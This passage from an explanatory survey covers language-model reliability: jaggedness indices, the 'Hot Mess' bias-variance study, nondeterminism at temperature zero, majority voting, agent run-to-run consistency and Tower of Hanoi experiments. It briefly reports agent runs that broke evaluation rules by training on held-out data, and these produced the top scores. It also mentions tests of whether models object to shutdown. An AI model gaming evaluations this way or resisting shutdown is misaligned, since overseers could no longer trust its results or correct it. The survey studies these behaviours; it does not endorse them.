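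The doubling depends on Gans's assumption that every point on the line is an equally likely question. Real users mostly ask about common subjects, which the training text also covers most densely, so they may land in long gaps less often than the formula implies. Bhatia's random test boards are the most extreme case, because they came from the same distribution as the training boards and almost always fell where coverage was good. A person who picks the easiest board is choosing from the region with the least coverage. The basic model can't represent that region because it scatters its points with the same density everywhere, though Gans mentions varying density as an extension.

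Gans also asks what changes when the user can tell how close a question is to a known point. Suppose a person will accept an average span of at most 6 metres. If they can't see the pylons, they should refuse the 6.8-metre bridge, even though an engineer would report an average of 5. Seeing the pylons would let them use the short spans and avoid the long ones, so even an unreliable model has some value. But this requires a trustworthy signal of reliability, and the network's own probabilities would not have provided one for the 15 puzzle. A user who trusted any move with a probability above 97% would have accepted the wrong move.

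### Where the term comes from

Researchers noticed the pattern long before they called it jagged. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, trace it to Moravec's paradox, the 1988 observation that high-level reasoning took much less computation than basic perception. They also cite GPT-3 (2020), which handled complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

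*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a study of office work by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), introduced the term "jagged technology frontier" for the uneven effect of AI assistance, which improves performance on some tasks and worsens it on others that seem about as difficult. The results first circulated as a working paper in September 2023.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and brief training in writing prompts. On a set of 18 product-development tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality than those without it. Other consultants worked on a business case designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, in which the right answer depended on combining a spreadsheet with interview notes. On that case,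 84.5% of the consultants without AI got the answer right, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these tasks no longer mark the boundary between what models can and cannot do.

In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used "jagged intelligence" to describe the uneven abilities of the models themselves, and the definition of jaggedness given earlier follows his use. How well people work with a model also depends on how they use it. A consultant who checks its work carefully may avoid being harmed by its mistakes, while one who trusts it too much can do worse than with no model at all.

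### Putting a number on jaggedness

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose to measure jaggedness against people. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. The result, called a z-score, gives the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the average person:

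z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

They cut off any value above 3 or below −3, so that one extraordinary ability can't dominate the result. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores across all the tasks:

J = √( average of (z − mean z)² )

J is zero when a model is equally far above or below people on every task, so a uniformly bad model counts as perfectly smooth. The maximum is 3.

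Their worked example uses two tasks. AIME 2025 is a difficult mathematics competition with 15 questions, on which people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 tests visual reasoning with puzzles, on which people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points.

| Model | Mathematics score | Visual score | Mathematics z | Visual z | Mean z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
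| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 41% | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 75% | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or about 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro improved on both tasks but much more on the visual one, so the two z-scores moved closer and J fell to 0.91.

Part of that fall comes from the mathematics test, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to the maximum of 15 and its successor had little room to improve. A model with perfect marks on both tests would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57, and J would still be 0.47. The remaining jaggedness would reflect how people's scores are spread on the two tests.

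J also depends on which people the models are compared with. The mathematics average comes from competitors, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, while the visual test uses a more general group. If the mathematics average came from ordinary adults, who would do far worse on AIME, both models would probably reach the cut-off of 3 in mathematics. J would still fall, from about 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro, but both models would look considerably more jagged even though their abilities had not changed.

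Morris and colleagues use the example to illustrate the method, not to judge either model, and the scores are already old. By September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% on a later test in the same series. With a different software setup, the model scored 99.9%, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes report. An index that used either score would measure the model together with its setup. Morris and colleagues recognise the difference between a model and a complete system, and suggest also measuring complete systems, including their tools.

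The choice of tasks can also predetermine the result. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had failed, and discarded 64 of their 315 families because fewer than three of four people had solved the original question. Those choices suit a search for surprising failures, but an index computed from such questions alone would leave out most of what the models do better than people.

Even a representative list has to divide abilities into tasks, and a broad task can hide failures on some of its cases. If the 15 puzzle counts as one task and the test boards are random, Bhatia's network scores 99.9%. If boards within 20 moves of the solution count as a separate task, the same network scores very low on that task. A person who can solve random boards can nearly always solve the easy ones too, so a test designer with people in mind would see no reason to separate them.

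## One question asked many times: random and systematic mistakes

Bhatia always took his network's most probable move, so its mistakes repeated exactly, but a chatbot that samples its answers may not repeat a mistake when asked the same question again. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked models each question at least 30 times to measure how much of their error is random.

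They tested reasoning models current in summer 2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. The tasks included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (fixing bugs in real software) and questions about the model's conduct, such as whether it would object to a shutdown. For each GPQA or MMLU question, they put ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and sampled three answers with each set. The variation they measured therefore comes partly from the prompt and partly from the random sampling of tokens.

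### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Bias is the gap between a model's average answer and the correct answer. Variance measures how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. With squared error, the two add up exactly:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance's share of the error:

error-incoherence = variance / error

A value of 0 means the model gives the same answer every time, so its error is entirely systematic. A value close to 1 means the average answer is nearly correct and almost all the error comes from variation between answers.

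Suppose a question has four options, A to D, and A is correct. We can write an answer as a list of four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, so the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). An answer's squared error is the sum of its squared differences from the correct answer, which is 0 for A and 2 for any other option.

A model that always picks B has an error of 2. Its average answer is also B, so bias² is 2, the variance is 0 and error-incoherence is 0. Now take a model that picks A half the time and spreads its other answers evenly over B, C and D. Its error averages 1, because half its answers score 2. Its average answer is (1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6), which gives

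bias² = (1 − 1/2)² + 3 × (1/6)² = 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3

The variance is the remaining 2/3. Since the total error is 1, error-incoherence is also 2/3. The table adds two more cases.

| How the model answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses evenly among all four | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A half the time, the rest spread evenly | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
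| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The last row shows why the name "error-incoherence" can be misleading. That model's wrong answers are all the same, yet its error-incoherence is 0.9 because it usually gives the right answer. When all the wrong answers are the same, error-incoherence equals the share of right answers. A high value means that a mistake would often disappear on another attempt, but the mistakes may still all be the same.

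For a whole test, the researchers add up the variance over all questions and divide it by the total error. Their main results use a version based on the logarithms of probabilities. For this version, they asked the commercial models to give a probability for every option. The squared version produced similar patterns.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

When Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by the average length of the model's reasoning, error-incoherence rose with length across the models and tasks. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. The researchers therefore also split the attempts at each question into those above and below the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent.

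This comparison holds the question fixed, but it doesn't show that extra length causes the scatter. A model that is undecided on a particular attempt may both write more and give more varied answers. A long argument can also justify more of the options than a short one. When the researchers used the models' settings to allow more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, which suggests that length alone isn't the cause.

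The effect of model size on the consistency of errors depended on question difficulty. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model they used (32 billion weights) reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On the easiest questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions.

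Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports a result that seems to conflict with this one. He ran two Qwen3 models with their written thinking on and off, and took eight answers to each problem. In all ten of his comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with thinking on. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the larger model's matching rate rose from 30% to 49%.

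Both findings can be true because the studies measure different things. Althoubi looks only at wrong answers and compares reasoning with no reasoning. Hägele and colleagues compare longer with shorter reasoning, and they count switching between right and wrong answers as variance. The model in the last row of the table would score high on both measures because its wrong answers always match and its error is mostly variance.

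### From the measurements to a forecast

Because harder tasks need longer reasoning, Hägele and colleagues also expect more advanced AI to fail in ways that look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of the co-authors, had introduced the idea in a blog post, where he argued that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

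They make an exception for models that developers train towards a badly chosen target. The resulting bias could become the main source of error as the others shrink.

RobertM objects in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the forecast relies on two meanings of "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent can't pursue a goal effectively. But by the paper's measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent even though it hardly ever errs. Its score would be no reason to think it couldn't pursue a harmful goal. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments, larger models were no less coherent than smaller ones.

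In a reply, the researchers' side accepted part of this, acknowledging that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein defended the forecast itself. He expects measured trends in bias and variance to predict the failures of advanced systems better than thought experiments do. He also thinks a model is much safer if its errors are mostly variance, because any unintended goal would then differ between runs. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent, but still present the results as some evidence for the forecast.

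The link between longer reasoning and less consistent errors doesn't depend on this dispute. The forecast also assumes that a pattern found on tests with known right answers holds for goals. The experiments can't check this, because bias is defined only relative to a target. Variance's share of the error also doesn't measure its size, and a rare systematic failure could still be the most dangerous kind.

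### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

At temperature zero, identical prompts should produce identical answers. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) by giving Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and letting it write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

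The differences start with rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

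A service processes requests from many users in batches, and Thinking Machines Lab found that the software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The answer one user gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Many people had assumed that the order varies because the processor does many calculations at once and they finish unpredictably, but the lab found that this isn't the cause when a language model generates text. The calculation gives exactly the same result when the set of requests is exactly the same.

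A change in the last digit matters only when two tokens are almost tied. But once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, and more differences can follow. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and type of processors also affect the output. The problem is worse in reasoning models, because a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

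Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The rewritten operations were slower, and a separate test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports reducing the average slowdown from about 62% to 34%. Exact repeatability helps researchers reproduce experiments, but it doesn't make answers more accurate.

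These differences can decide whether a whole task succeeds. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two runs of the same coding model at temperature zero and found that 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other.

### Majority voting

If some of a model's errors are random, asking several times and taking the most common answer should remove many of them. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method, known as self-consistency. The model writes several chains of thought for the same question at a temperature above zero, and a program counts only the final answers and returns the most common one. The method works when different sound arguments lead to the same answer while mistaken ones lead to different answers. With 40 chains per question, Google's PaLM-540B solved 74.4% of the school mathematics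 problems in GSM8K, up from 56.5% when it always took the most probable token.

Whether voting helps depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on each of two questions. On the first question, its wrong answers are spread over six alternatives, each with a probability of 10%. In 40 votes, the right answer gets 16 on average and each wrong answer gets 4, so the right answer almost always wins. On the second question, a single wrong answer has a probability of 45%. In 40 votes, that answer gets 18 on average and the right answer gets 16, and the right answer wins only about one time in three. With 1,000 votes, the right answer wins only about 4% of the time. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that as the number of votes grows, the more probable of two answers is increasingly certain to beat the other, whether or not it is correct.

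Voting therefore reduces variance but not bias. If a model recommends walking to the car wash on every attempt, the majority answer will be the same. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with a similar method, averaging o4-mini's probabilities over groups of up to 32 attempts at each GPQA question. Variance fell in proportion to group size, while bias did not change.

On hard questions, voting can make a model's mistakes more consistent while raising its average score. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested a small Qwen model and a small Llama model on 198 science problems. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the problems for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. But average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the chance of a right answer on a few problems rose by as much as 66 or 70 percentage points.

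Stronger models can gain little from voting for a different reason. They already give the same answer nearly every time. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. For GPT-5, voting corrected 18 wrong answers and made no right answers wrong. Most of the leading models' remaining errors were repeated ones. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that as models grew, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while errors that appeared in every sample stayed about as common or became more so. This matches Hägele and colleagues' result for easy questions, but not for the hardest ones.

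Agreement is also a weak sign that an answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers, with 50 attempts at each question. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model and GPQA was hard for it, so the figure itself doesn't carry over to current models. Part of the agreement came from a bias towards certain positions in the list of options, which can occur without any knowledge of the subject.

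Asking several models removes errors peculiar to one of them, but not errors they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. But on average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

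A better way of choosing among the answers could recover some of this loss. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) took 16 answers to each question from three models. The majority was right 78.4% of the time, but the right answer appeared somewhere among the 16 in 87.7% of cases, so a perfect verifier could have gained about nine points. The models' own confidence is a poor substitute for a verifier. Althoubi tried seven ways of giving confident answers more weight, in 280 combinations of method, model and test, and none reliably beat a plain vote.

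### Agents that succeed once but not every time

Voting is harder with agents, models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. Users can't simply count two attempts at writing a program as votes for the same answer, and they can't undo some actions, such as sending a payment. They therefore need to know how often an agent succeeds on a single attempt and whether it can do so again.

Agents with the same average success rate can differ in how consistent they are. Suppose a steady agent always solves the same 60% of tasks, while an erratic agent has a 60% chance of solving each task on any run. Over three runs, the erratic agent solves only 21.6% of tasks every time (0.6³), but 93.6% at least once (1 − 0.4³). For the steady agent, both figures are 60%. Researchers call the share of tasks solved at least once in k runs pass@k, and the share solved in all k runs pass^k.

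In *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted 107 planning and optimisation tasks three times each. It solved 47 at least once but only 14 every time. Of the 34 hardest tasks, it solved 11 at least once and one every time. *SWE Atlas* (2026) also found that coding agents' scores were two to three times higher when one success was enough than when every attempt had to succeed.

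These agents are much less consistent than GPT-6.2 Astra was on Kelly and colleagues' short questions, where its two figures were nearly equal. The models differ, but the agents' tasks are also longer. An agent makes many choices in a row, and each affects what it sees next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 attempts at repairing software and found that repeated attempts often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, then followed different strategies. The overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers counted, so an improvement of two or three points on a single run may be chance.

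Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the service allowed it. The researchers measured consistency as

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of a task's five runs that succeeded. A task counts as 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, as 0.36 if four succeed and as 0.04 if three succeed. Consistency was low for all the models. A broader index of reliability, which also covered changes in wording and how well the models judged their own chances, improved only slightly over the 24 months, although accuracy rose considerably.

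Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their runs vary more. The formula may also contribute, because an agent that fails every time gets a perfect consistency score. A weak model that begins to solve some tasks on some attempts becomes less consistent by this measure, even though it has become more useful.

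Some newer models appear steadier when their results are averaged. *EvoWeb* (2026) ran a web development test three times and found that Claude Fable 5's overall grade had a standard deviation of 0.004, compared with about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8. But an overall grade can stay the same while individual results change. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 18% to 46% of 50 repeated tasks gave varying results, depending on the model, yet improvements and declines nearly cancelled out across all tasks.

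In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured how much agents' results varied on a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six combinations of agent software and model 52 times each and scored the resulting programs on a million flights that the agents never saw. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. Scores from identical runs typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. With three runs of each, a comparison of two combinations would favour the weaker one 28% to 44% of the time.

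The same variation is useful when someone can check the results. Choosing the best of three attempts raised the typical score by 0.0081, nearly as much as the gap between the best and worst combinations. The choice has to exclude attempts that break the rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation. Only ten of the 312 runs broke the rules, but they included the seven highest scores.

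## The Tower of Hanoi: errors over long chains of steps

Agents vary from run to run partly because their tasks are long, but long tasks usually differ from short ones in other ways too. The Tower of Hanoi lets researchers change the length of a task and very little else. The puzzle has three pegs, with disks stacked on the first peg from largest at the bottom to smallest at the top. A player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

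To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk across, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one:

moves for n disks = 2 × (moves for n − 1 disks) + 1 = 2^n − 1

Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575. The next move is always easy to find. One well-known method alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction around the pegs, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

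### Apple's four puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In checkers jumping, the player swaps the positions of n red and n blue pieces in a row with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In river crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and an actor may be with someone else's agent only if their own agent is there too. In blocks world, the player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks.

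The researchers mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without long thinking, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt for Claude and the DeepSeek models. A program replayed the moves, accepting solutions that were longer than necessary but rejecting any with an illegal move.

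With thinking on, Claude solved the five-disk tower almost every time and the eight-disk tower almost never. The other reasoning models' accuracy also fell as each puzzle grew, then dropped to nearly zero. On the smallest puzzles, the models without long thinking did as well or better and used fewer tokens, because the reasoning models often kept exploring wrong solutions after finding a correct one. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds failed on large ones.

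Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also began to write less, although most were far below their token limit. Shojaee and colleagues then gave the models a procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi and another for checkers jumping. The models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. Following a method should take much less work than finding one, so the researchers concluded that the models were limited in carrying out logical steps and that their reasoning did not generalise beyond a certain complexity.

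### Which criticisms hold

Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen argues that the experiments measured limits on output, not on reasoning.

A move takes about ten tokens to write, so a 64,000-token limit allows the 4,095 moves of a twelve-disk tower but not the 8,191 moves of a thirteen-disk one. The limit is a fair objection to any result above twelve disks, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those results from their revised paper. But it can't explain the failures at eight disks, where the answer needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models choose to cut long answers short. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That would explain an incomplete list but not a wrong move, and in the ten-disk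 tower the first wrong move typically came within about the first 100 moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output explanation directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still had difficulty at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, with difficulties from four disks onwards. The pair mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

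The criticism of the river-crossing test was correct. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, and Shojaee and colleagues had counted those attempts as failures. They withdrew these cases but pointed out that their models already failed with three pairs and a boat for two, which takes 11 moves. That defence holds for the models they tested, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with two-person boats. The number of moves is also a poor guide to this puzzle's difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably moved 100 pairs across with a boat for four, and it struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

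Lawsen also objects to failing a whole solution for one mistake, because even a very accurate model will eventually make one in a long enough list of moves. A score of zero therefore need not mean that the model can't follow the procedure at all, since it may have made 100 correct moves before an illegal one.

Finally, Lawsen asked several models to write a program that solves the fifteen-disk tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did so with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. These models evidently had access to the method already, which explains why supplying the algorithm made no difference. They may have recalled the program, since it is widely available online, so the result is weak evidence that they could have worked it out.

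Shojaee and colleagues answer that supplying an algorithm also failed to help with checkers jumping, which is less familiar. However, the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle was a trial-and-error search, in which the model tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends. It didn't specify which moves to make, so the model still had to find the solution. The checkers result is therefore weak evidence about whether the model can follow instructions.

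### The defence from reliability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, defended the study. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, his essay on it, argues that the study confirms an old weakness of neural networks, which generalise within the range of their training data and tend to break down outside it. Marcus concedes that many people also fail with eight disks. But people invented computers to do long, tedious work reliably, and in Marcus's view a general AI should be as dependable as a computer. Mirzadeh, one of the study's lead authors, told Marcus that its argument rested on the models' written thoughts, which showed a process that was "not logical and intelligent", and did not require people to have no limits.

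Marcus is right that a system that makes mistakes in a seven-disk tower can't be trusted to carry out long procedures on its own. Whether it reasons is a separate question. A person who knows the method but loses track at move 90 has still reasoned about the puzzle, despite carrying out the solution badly. The disagreement over tools is about what a test is for. Shojaee and colleagues exclude programs because they want to examine the steps. Someone who only needs the tower solved would let the model write a program.

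### Do small errors have to compound?

In the cipher task, the chance of a flawless answer was the accuracy of one step raised to the power of the number of steps. Applied to the tower, the same formula gives the accuracy a model needs for an even chance of making no mistakes:

accuracy needed per move = 0.5^(1 / number of moves)

| Disks | Moves | Accuracy needed per move |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97.8% |
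| 7 | 127 | 99.46% |
| 8 | 255 | 99.73% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 99.93% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 99.998% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 99.99993% |

For twenty disks, the error rate has to be below one in a million. This requirement alone does not establish that any system with a nonzero error rate must fail on long tasks, or that the arithmetic fully explains Apple's collapse. We can check two further predictions of the formula against Apple's results.

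Since each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, it should roughly square the chance of success. DeepSeek-R1's results fit this prediction. It solved the eight-disk tower in 18.2% of attempts, so it should solve nine disks about 3.3% of the time, or less than once in 25 attempts, and its score at nine disks was about zero. Claude's results do not seem to fit. Marcus puts its accuracy at seven disks below 80%. If it was close to 80%, the formula predicts 64% at eight disks, but Claude almost always failed there.

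The formula treats every move as equally risky, so it also predicts that the first mistake will come after about the same number of moves in any large tower. But Claude sometimes got past 100 moves with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve. Its error rate per move therefore seems to depend on the size of the puzzle. This may be because models working on large towers tend, as Lawsen notes, to skip the intermediate positions and go straight to the final list of moves. The model must then keep track of every disk internally, and a larger tower has more disks to track.

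R1 failed completely at eight disks at temperature zero and did slightly better with sampling, so random choice of tokens was not the main cause. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which includes GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview among its models, uses the same formula to explain a sharp collapse once a puzzle exceeds a model's capacity to track it. But these are different explanations, because a constant error rate makes success decline smoothly, while a limited tracking capacity would make the error rate itself rise.

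The formula also assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of moves, its chance of completing ten disks without one is about 0.003%. If it detects and corrects 99 of every 100 mistakes, only one move in 10,000 stays wrong, and its chance of success rises to 90%. The puzzle allows such recovery because a player can reach the goal from any legal position. A legal but useless move only lengthens the solution, as long as the model continues from the disks' actual positions.

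Mistakes can also cluster. With an error rate of 0.1% on every move, a model completes ten disks 36% of the time. If it instead makes no errors in half its runs and errs on 0.2% of moves in the other half, the success rate rises to 56%, even though the average error rate is the same. But if the mistakes cluster on one move that the model always gets wrong, every run fails.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

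Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated carrying out a plan from making one. They gave models a table that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

Without written thinking, all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, was less than 50% likely to still be right after 15 turns. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, that likelihood would have taken about 69 turns to fall to 50%, so the models must have become less accurate as they went on.

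To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The largest models were nearly perfect when all the earlier answers were correct, so the length of the conversation was not the problem for them. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A model trained to continue a text in the most likely way will tend to continue a text full of errors with more errors. Larger models were no less susceptible to self-conditioning than smaller ones.

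Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written thoughts did not refer to the earlier answers. Training for correct results may have weakened the tendency to imitate the preceding text, or working out each turn afresh may have been enough to prevent the effect. Removing old turns also helped the non-thinking models, although this is possible only when the latest total contains everything the model needs.

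The researchers then asked for many additions in one turn and looked for the longest list that a model could add correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Large models that answered without writing out steps managed no more than six. GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. At that rate, it would complete a ten-disk tower 90% of the time if the tower's moves were as easy as these additions.

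When per-step accuracy is already high, small gains greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% looks like a minor improvement on a short test, but a model that had a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task would then have the same chance of completing a 693-step task.

### A million moves without a mistake

Even an error rate of one in 10,000 steps would make a model almost certain to fail at a twenty-disk tower, which takes over a million moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed one by giving each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without long reasoning. Each call received a fixed strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the new positions, which a program passed to the next call. No call included the rest of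 the history, so old mistakes in it could not make new ones more likely.

The program also took votes on every move. It kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is correct with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance of accepting the wrong move with a lead of k votes is

chance of a wrong move = 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the chance of choosing a wrong move at each step is about one in a billion, so the full solution of a million moves would be correct about 99.9% of the time. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, which keeps the amount of computation manageable. Voting on whole solutions would be useless, because hardly any complete list of a million moves would be correct.

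The calculation holds only if the right answer is the most probable one at every step, and some steps were harder than others. One move took 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. The program discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, which left far fewer moves on which the first two answers were both wrong. The final solution contained all 1,048,575 moves and no errors.

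This result shows that a system built on an unreliable model can succeed over a million steps. It doesn't show that the model could have organised the work, because people chose the strategy and divided the task, and an ordinary program stored the position and counted the votes.

### Where voting fails

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same approach on both the tower and checkers jumping. They gave the models an optimal strategy for each puzzle, which Apple had not done in its checkers test. In the tower with up to twelve disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move, which is low enough for voting to work well. In checkers jumping, most moves were almost free of errors, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time, so extra votes on those moves make the wrong answer more certain.

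The table shows GPT-5.2's results at low reasoning effort. In the last column, the model also predicted eight moves ahead whenever its first answers disagreed, and the program combined predictions that started from neighbouring positions.

| Pieces of each colour | Moves | One answer per move | Voting | Voting with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
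| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Success with voting was 0% with 15 disks and 96% with 16, because the model was prone to errors on particular moves in the smaller puzzle. If errors were spread evenly, success would fall steadily as the puzzle grew. Looking ahead helped with these moves, probably because a wrong move leads to a contradiction a few steps later, which the model can detect. Different models had trouble with different moves, so using several models might also help.

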